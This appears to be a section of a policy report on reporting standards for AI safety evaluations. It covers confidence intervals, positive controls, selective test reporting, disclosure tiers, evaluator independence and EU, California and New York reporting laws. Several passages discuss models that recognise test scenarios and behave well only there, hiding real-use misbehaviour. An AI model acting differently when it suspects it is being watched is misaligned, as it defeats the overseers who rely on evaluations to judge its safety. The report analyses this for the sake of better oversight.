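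Sometimes the reported counts are enough to show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Readers can calculate that the difference is 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 11 if the two sets of results are treated as independent. They can also see that the difference looks larger or smaller depending on how it is presented, since Mythos 5.2 found 10% more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 but missed 44% fewer.

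A report of no harmful answers must also state how many tests were run. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 1%, it has about a 5% chance of giving none in 299 independent tests. Kaur (2026) uses this calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to show which safety claims a clean result can support. If 299 tests produce no harmful answers, a developer can reasonably claim that the rate is below 1%. To claim that it is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 tests with no harmful answers.

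Even a very large test provides little evidence about very rare harms. By Kaur's calculation, a clean result on 100,000 prompts would only double the odds that the true rate is 1 in 140,000 rather than 1 in 70,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, and nobody knows the rates for most catastrophic misuse. But a developer who reports a clean result should still say what rate the test could have detected.

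### Baselines

Comparing a model's score with that of human experts or an earlier model helps readers judge how capable the model is. When testers try to draw out harmful behaviour and fail, readers instead need to know whether the same testers, using the same methods, would have succeeded with a dangerous model.

Kaur's analysis shows why. Suppose a team's attacks succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the attacks fail against a new model, that is fairly strong evidence of safety, because failure is nine times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If the attacks succeed against 85% of safe models and still 90% of dangerous ones, failure is only 1.5 times as likely for a safe model.

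Nobody knows these rates precisely for real teams. A developer could still have its testers try their methods on an earlier model with a known weakness and report whether they found the weakness. This works like a laboratory's positive control, a sample known to contain the substance a test is supposed to detect. The suggestion is an inference from Kaur's argument and does not come from STREAM, which includes comparisons with people and other models but no check of this kind.

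### Signs that the model recognised the test

Models sometimes behave differently when something in a prompt suggests a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test scenarios and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2%, but its rate in real use will be 10% if nothing there looks like a test.

Under the network's guide, if a model mentions that it may be in a test, testers should report this with the results and discuss how it might affect them. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic therefore considers its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model's 3.1% rate in the sandbox test therefore needs more caution than the same rate for a model that rarely suspected a test.

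The frequency of these remarks is an imperfect measure because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as the guide points out, and may mention a test without behaving any differently. Reporting the rate of bad behaviour separately for scenarios with and without such remarks would be more informative. A gap between the two rates would be a warning sign but not proof, because the most artificial-looking scenarios may also differ in other ways.

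Testers should also report how they searched for signs of test recognition, even if they found none. "We saw no signs of test recognition" could mean that a program searched every transcript or that someone read a few. CONSORT has the same requirement for harms in drug trials.

### Tests that the developer left out

METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, so a large developer may have that many results to choose from. If a new model were exactly as good as its predecessor, about 11 of 212 independent comparisons would show a statistically significant difference by chance, and about five of those would favour the new model. By reporting only those five, a developer could make the new model look better without falsifying any result.

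Developers may omit a test result for innocent reasons, such as a bug in the test or scores close to 100% for all models. But as with outcome switching in medicine, readers can judge the reason only if they know about the omission. A list would be enough, with a line for each test giving its name, the model version, whether the result appears in the report and, if it doesn't, why. The list should include tests of earlier versions if those tests influenced the decision to release the model.

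Existing guidance does not call for publishing the full list of tests. The network tells testers to keep records of the settings they discarded, and describes writing down the planned experiments in advance as best practice. The Canadian institute does not mention unreported tests. The *Evaluation Cards* proposal comes closest, with a question about unreported tests of earlier versions. The recommendation to publish the full list is inferred from drug trials, where careful reporting of the published studies did not help readers find the unpublished ones.

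### A shorter core

A developer with 50 tests would have to make about 500 entries to complete the ten-item list for each test. Experience with other checklists suggests that many of these entries would be careless. *PLOS ONE*'s request for a checklist with 38 subitems barely changed what authors reported, and about a fifth of the claims on completed checklists for medical imaging research did not match the papers. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid reporting formats could encourage gaming.

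*Nature*'s shorter checklist had better results, perhaps only because *Nature* also enforced it. But a short list is easier to enforce, since an editor or outside reviewer can check five entries in a few minutes.

The detail required should also depend on the claim. A tester who wants to show that a model *can* do something harmful needs one reproducible example, and a precise rate adds little. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction and do not apply their criticism to testing meant only to discover problems. Reporting should be strictest for results that developers cite as evidence that a model is safe enough to release.

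Five entries for each such result would prevent the largest errors described above: the claim and what would overturn it; the model version and its safeguards; the number of attempts and other limits on effort; the counts with a confidence interval; and the grader and its errors. The report would also need one list of all tests run. The remaining details could go in an appendix, unless the developer knows that one might reverse the conclusion. For instance, frequent signs that the model recognized it was being tested would belong beside the score.

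The choice of these five entries is a judgement, and nobody has tested whether it helps readers. Researchers could test this by giving people the same results with and without the entries and asking them which claims the evidence supports.

An invented result shows what the core could add. A developer announces that its model "refused 99.6% of attempts to obtain harmful help" and is therefore safe to release. The five entries read:

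| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A persistent user gets harmful help with fewer than 5% of requests. An upper confidence limit of 5% or more would delay the release. |
| Model | The version of 3 March, with the same filters as the product; no changes before release |
| Effort | 10 attempts per request, with rewording allowed |
| Result | At least one harmful answer for 12 of 400 requests (3%; 95% confidence interval 1.7% to 5.2%); 16 harmful answers in 4,000 attempts |
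| Grader | A language model flagged 60 answers, and people confirmed 16 as harmful. They also read 500 of the 3,940 answers it had passed and found none harmful. |

The announcement is accurate, since 16 harmful answers in 4,000 attempts is 0.4%. But the upper confidence limit is 5.2%, so by the developer's own rule the test does not support the release. The grader may also have missed some harmful answers. A random sample of 500 answers that it passed contained none, but that is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, or as many as 24 more harmful answers among all those it passed.

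## What can be done when the details cannot be published, and who checks?

A developer can publish most of what readers need to interpret a safety result without helping a criminal or a competitor. For instance, the five entries in the invented report above contain nothing dangerous. The details that are difficult to publish are the test questions, the methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, and facts about its training. Several schemes let an outsider check such details on the public's behalf. These schemes depend on the outsider being independent and having enough access, and no law in force in December 2026 ensures both.

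### Reasons for withholding details

Safety concerns may justify withholding some details but be a poor excuse for omitting others. The table sorts details by the reason a developer might give for withholding them.

| Reason | Details it can cover | Details it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Dangerous questions and answers, full threat models, working ways round safeguards | Numbers of questions and attempts, overall scores, the grader's error rates |
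| Contamination of the test | Questions and answer key | A retired or invented question, how the developer ran the test |
| Trade secrets | Training data, model design, custom software | Which version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, what result would overturn the claim |
| Legal exposure | Participants' identities, export-controlled information, material under a confidentiality agreement | Unfavourable results |

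The right-hand column is a judgement, but existing guidance supports much of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, drew on expert discussions to write its *Issue Brief* on biological tests. The brief recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with any hazardous details removed. It also recommends publishing overall scores, even from private tests.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes its Canadian counterpart's advice as "selective disclosure", in which testers withhold dangerous datasets and ways round safeguards to prevent misuse and contamination (the leaking of test questions into later models' training data). SecureBio goes further and keeps some tasks from everyone outside the organisation. If a model does much better on the tasks SecureBio has shared than on the ones it has not, the shared tasks have probably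 leaked. Readers can therefore get evidence about contamination without seeing any questions.

Legal exposure is the weakest reason for withholding details, because the results most likely to help someone sue a developer are the ones the public most needs to see.

Elicitation is the hardest case. A full account of how testers got dangerous answers out of a model would show others how to do it, but without one readers can't tell whether the testers tried hard enough. Many experts in the Frontier Model Forum's discussions wanted developers to publish these methods, but there was no consensus. The Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent and the general approach, such as whether the model had tools. Knowing whether testers spent two hours or 500 is often enough for a reader to spot a weak effort.

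### An example claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives novices "no uplift above threshold", meaning no more help towards a biological weapon than the developer considers acceptable. The evidence is a private test of 200 questions about laboratory problems, and the developer decided beforehand that a score below 40% would rule out serious help. The model gets 62 questions right, or 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 38%, so the claim looks sound.

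But the model refused to answer 50 of the questions, and the developer counted the refusals as wrong answers. The model got 41% of the other 150 right. If the refused questions were no harder than the rest, someone who got around the refusals might get the model to score above the threshold. The test therefore can't support the claim, but nobody outside the company knows about the refusals.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

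Under the Forum's scheme, a developer sorts the information from a biological test into three tiers:

1. **Public:** the research question, the general method, who took part, which models the developer tested, example tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations.
2. **Trusted networks:** full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and elicitation. The recipients can include government agencies, trusted researchers and other AI developers.
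3. **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets. Only those responsible for dealing with the risk see these, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency.

The developer then considers whether the result makes any of the information more sensitive. Eight of the 18 kinds of information on the Forum's list can change tier for this reason. For example, naming the model is normally harmless, but if the model has an unrepaired weakness, criminals can learn from the report which model to use. The Forum suggests that developers could share such a weakness more widely after repairing it, or after a fixed time such as 12 months.

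In the example, the public would learn the topic, the general method, the score of 31% and the developer's conclusion. The Forum also wants developers to explain their analysis well enough for readers to assess it critically, so a conscientious developer would mention the refusals. If the developer left them out, a trusted recipient of the detailed methods might notice the refusals, but the scheme does not require that person to tell the public.

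Deciding what to publish based on a test's result is sensible in a single case, but across many tests it could produce a misleading record. If developers keep worrying results private, the published ones will be mostly reassuring, as they were with the antidepressant trials. Developers could reduce this problem by announcing each test before running it and later saying so if they withhold the result.

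According to the Forum, some experts favour more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a capability. Outsiders need the details to review such a claim, and describing tests that the model failed is less likely to help anyone cause harm. "No uplift above threshold" is such a claim, so by their reasoning the developer in the example should publish more than usual.

### STREAM's attestations

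STREAM lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail without losing credit if it provides a third-party attestation. The developer gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, then states in its model report what it shared and with whom, and includes the body's statement. The rule covers proprietary methods as well as dangerous information. McCaslin and colleagues mark the criteria they expect to involve sensitive details, but developers may use attestations elsewhere if they reasonably believe that publication would harm the public interest.

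The value of an attestation depends on its wording. "We have received the developer's prompts" shows only that the prompts exist. "We read the prompts and all 200 answers, and consider the elicitation adequate" is a finding for which others could later hold its author accountable. When the quality of elicitation depends on secret details, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an attestation of its rigour, which is closer to the second statement. They don't give general requirements for what an attestation must contain. It should probably at least name the body that made it and who paid that body, and state what the body saw, what it checked and what it could not see.

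In the example, the institute would notice the refusals if it read all the answers, but not if it received only the prompts. For full credit under STREAM, a developer should also disclose how far refusals affected the test, for instance by giving the number of refused questions. That number is not dangerous to publish, so the developer would have no good reason to replace it with an attestation. A reader told that 50 of 200 questions were refused could see the problem without the institute's help.

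### The NeurIPS proposal

The Frontier Model Forum and STREAM address what a developer may leave out. In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS also limit what authors may conclude when they leave details out. Authors would list their safety claims in a "claim inventory". For each claim, they would choose a tier and state which version they tested and under what conditions.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
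|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only; it cannot justify a release or show that a model is below a threshold |

Public disclosure is the default. Authors who want another disclosure tier must justify it in writing, and reviewers can disagree. For a controlled claim about a subject such as biological weapons, a panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence in a secure environment run by a partner, such as a government institute. The panel would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim. If even a confidential panel cannot see the evidence, the authors must narrow the claim to what readers can verify.

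The developer in the example would probably choose the controlled tier. The panel would receive the questions, the grading rules and the score for each question, so it should find the 50 refusals. The authors would then have to retest the model or narrow their claim, perhaps to "the model scored 31% with its refusals active". In the restricted tier, they could say they had run an internal test, but they would have to remove the claim "no uplift above threshold".

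Vishwarupe and colleagues invent a case in which a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. Their imaginary panel finds that the automated grader disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample, and that the reported result does not allow for this. The model was also given no agent tools, and nobody checked whether it recognised the test. The panel calls these gaps minor and finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope.

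That seems lenient. Eight per cent of 2,400 is 192 answers, which could easily matter if the model was close to the threshold. A determined criminal would also give the model tools. But readers of the panel's statement could reach that view without seeing any dangerous prompts.

### Objections to controlled review

Authors might exaggerate how sensitive their evidence is to avoid publishing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that reviewers would check the choice of tier, that the panel could move evidence into the public tier, and that the conference could reject papers whose authors had asked for secrecy in bad faith. Authors would gain little from choosing the restricted tier, because they would have to give up their main conclusion. This is the best feature of the proposal, since it discourages secrecy without forcing anyone to publish dangerous material.

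Reviewers' time is a more serious limit. A trial run would cover at most five papers a year and take 200 to 300 hours, or 40 to 60 hours per paper. If reviewing one safety result in a model report took as long, a developer with 50 results would need 2,000 to 3,000 hours of expert time for a single model, which is more than one person works in a year. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose spreading the work among several institutions and using a single reviewer for less dangerous subjects. Even so, confidential review is realistic only for the few results that a developer relies on most.

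Companies could also avoid the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility of peer review, and that a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence is informative. Companies do want that credibility for some research papers. But they justify releasing a model mainly in its model report, which no conference reviews, so the proposal would miss many of the claims that matter most.

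All these schemes also depend on developers giving outsiders access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside testers, Apollo Research and UK AISI, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators usually see a model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning, but not its internal workings.

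Developers have reason to be cautious. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible words may be able to work out details of its design, and one who can retrain the model may learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can likely manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, access logs and confidentiality agreements. They concede that some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

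Confidentiality terms can give a developer too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such control could undermine the evaluators' independence. Their attestation is worth little if the developer can decide which files they open and which notes they keep.

### Evaluators and the AEF-1 standard

A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors supply a missing detail, which may be one reason expert checking worked at *BMJ Open*. Nobody outside an AI company has quite that power over a model report. Independent evaluators come closest to checking reports as an editor would, and they have had their own standard since December 2025.

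AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The forum is a network of evaluators that the nonprofit research group Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators must have enough technical access to assess what they are testing, and they must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The developer must not control them organisationally or financially. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

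SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, describes how it applies the standard:

- It tests versions close to the planned release and asks for others without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.
- It discloses whether the developer paid and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
- It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text.
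- Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.
- If SecureBio withholds anything, it states whether this materially affects its conclusions.

The last rule is especially useful because without it readers can't tell whether a missing passage contains a technicality or a reason to reject the conclusion. These are SecureBio's own descriptions of its practice, but its report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes results with and without the model's usual refusals. SecureBio's terms are also stricter than those for METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

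METR has published AEF-1 checklists with some of its own reports, and these show a weakness in the standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. The checklist asks whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. METR answered "No", although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was accurate, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed an obvious conflict of interest.

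Bak-Coleman's source is the assessment's own disclosures section, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the question did not require it. But the checklist for METR's May 2026 report on risks at several companies, including OpenAI, did not mention that a researcher who contributed to the report had recently left OpenAI.

Medical and scientific journals usually ask about recent competing interests. *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add a question about job offers. The panel in the NeurIPS proposal would already have stricter rules, under which members step aside if they have received funding from the authors' organisation in the past two years or co-written a paper with the authors in the past five.

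Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. He mentions Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. He acknowledges that no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. His examples reveal gaps in the checklist, but they don't show that any evaluator's findings were biased.

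An evaluator that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, even if it takes no money, and a better checklist would not change that. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by evaluators they have chosen, and calls for a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also considers how to separate the people who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out.

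In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. It also says the evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company.

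Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publicly report the outcome. This would apply the idea of a claim inventory to companies' own safety claims, which the NeurIPS proposal largely does not cover. An embedded evaluator could also have found the refusals in the example by looking through the test records. Companies have so far agreed to such arrangements voluntarily, so they can end them.

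### Legal duties to report

Governments can require information from developers without their consent. The European Union and California already require the largest developers to report on serious risks, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report on a new model | Risk assessment, test results, safeguards, and why the risk is acceptable | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators | Much the same as in California |
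| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary if needed to assess or reduce risks | The public; a state emergency office also gets summaries of risks from internal use | The public and a new state office |
| What developers may redact | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires; for the public, also sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards | Details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break the law | Much the same as in California |
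| Who verifies it | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can also investigate | No compulsory audit; the attorney general can sue | No compulsory audit; the attorney general can sue |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act imposes the legal duties, and the Code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply. Most leading Western developers signed its safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

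Under the Code, the AI Office gets much more information than the public does. Developers must tell it the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, which is close to stating what would overturn the claim. They also provide random samples of inputs and outputs from their tests. If the AI Office received five such samples from the test in the example, there would be about a three-in-four chance that at least one was a refusal, which might lead an attentive official to ask how many other refusals there were.

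The AI Office is therefore the nearest thing to an editor, but these developers only have to send it the report by the time the model goes on sale, and they do not need its approval first. Its power to demand information from them and fine them began only in August 2026, and they have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The public may never see the Office's questions or the answers.

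The Code also normally requires independent outside evaluation. Developers can skip it if they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, from seeing only a model's answers to full access to its internal workings, with comprehensive information about how the developer built it. They think the lowest level might suit a minor update and the highest a model with a large jump in ability. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have.

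California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish their safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes the summaries in the table. A company that redacts information must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years.

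These rules on redaction are good, but they may rarely matter because the law requires only a *summary* of the risk assessment. Unlike a blacked-out page, a summary usually doesn't show readers that something is missing. In the example, the developer could publish the score of 31%, state that it had found no uplift above its threshold and leave out the refusals. It would not have to explain the omission, because it would have redacted nothing.

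SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could perhaps argue that the unexplained 31% was misleading, but would first have to learn about the refusals. The most likely source of that information is an employee, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

New York's legislature passed a somewhat different bill in 2025, but the state later amended it to follow California's law closely. The main differences are that developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. If the new office has technical staff, it could ask the kind of questions the AI Office can ask.

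Compulsory audits may follow. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not need a developer to invite them back, though politicians would control their budget.
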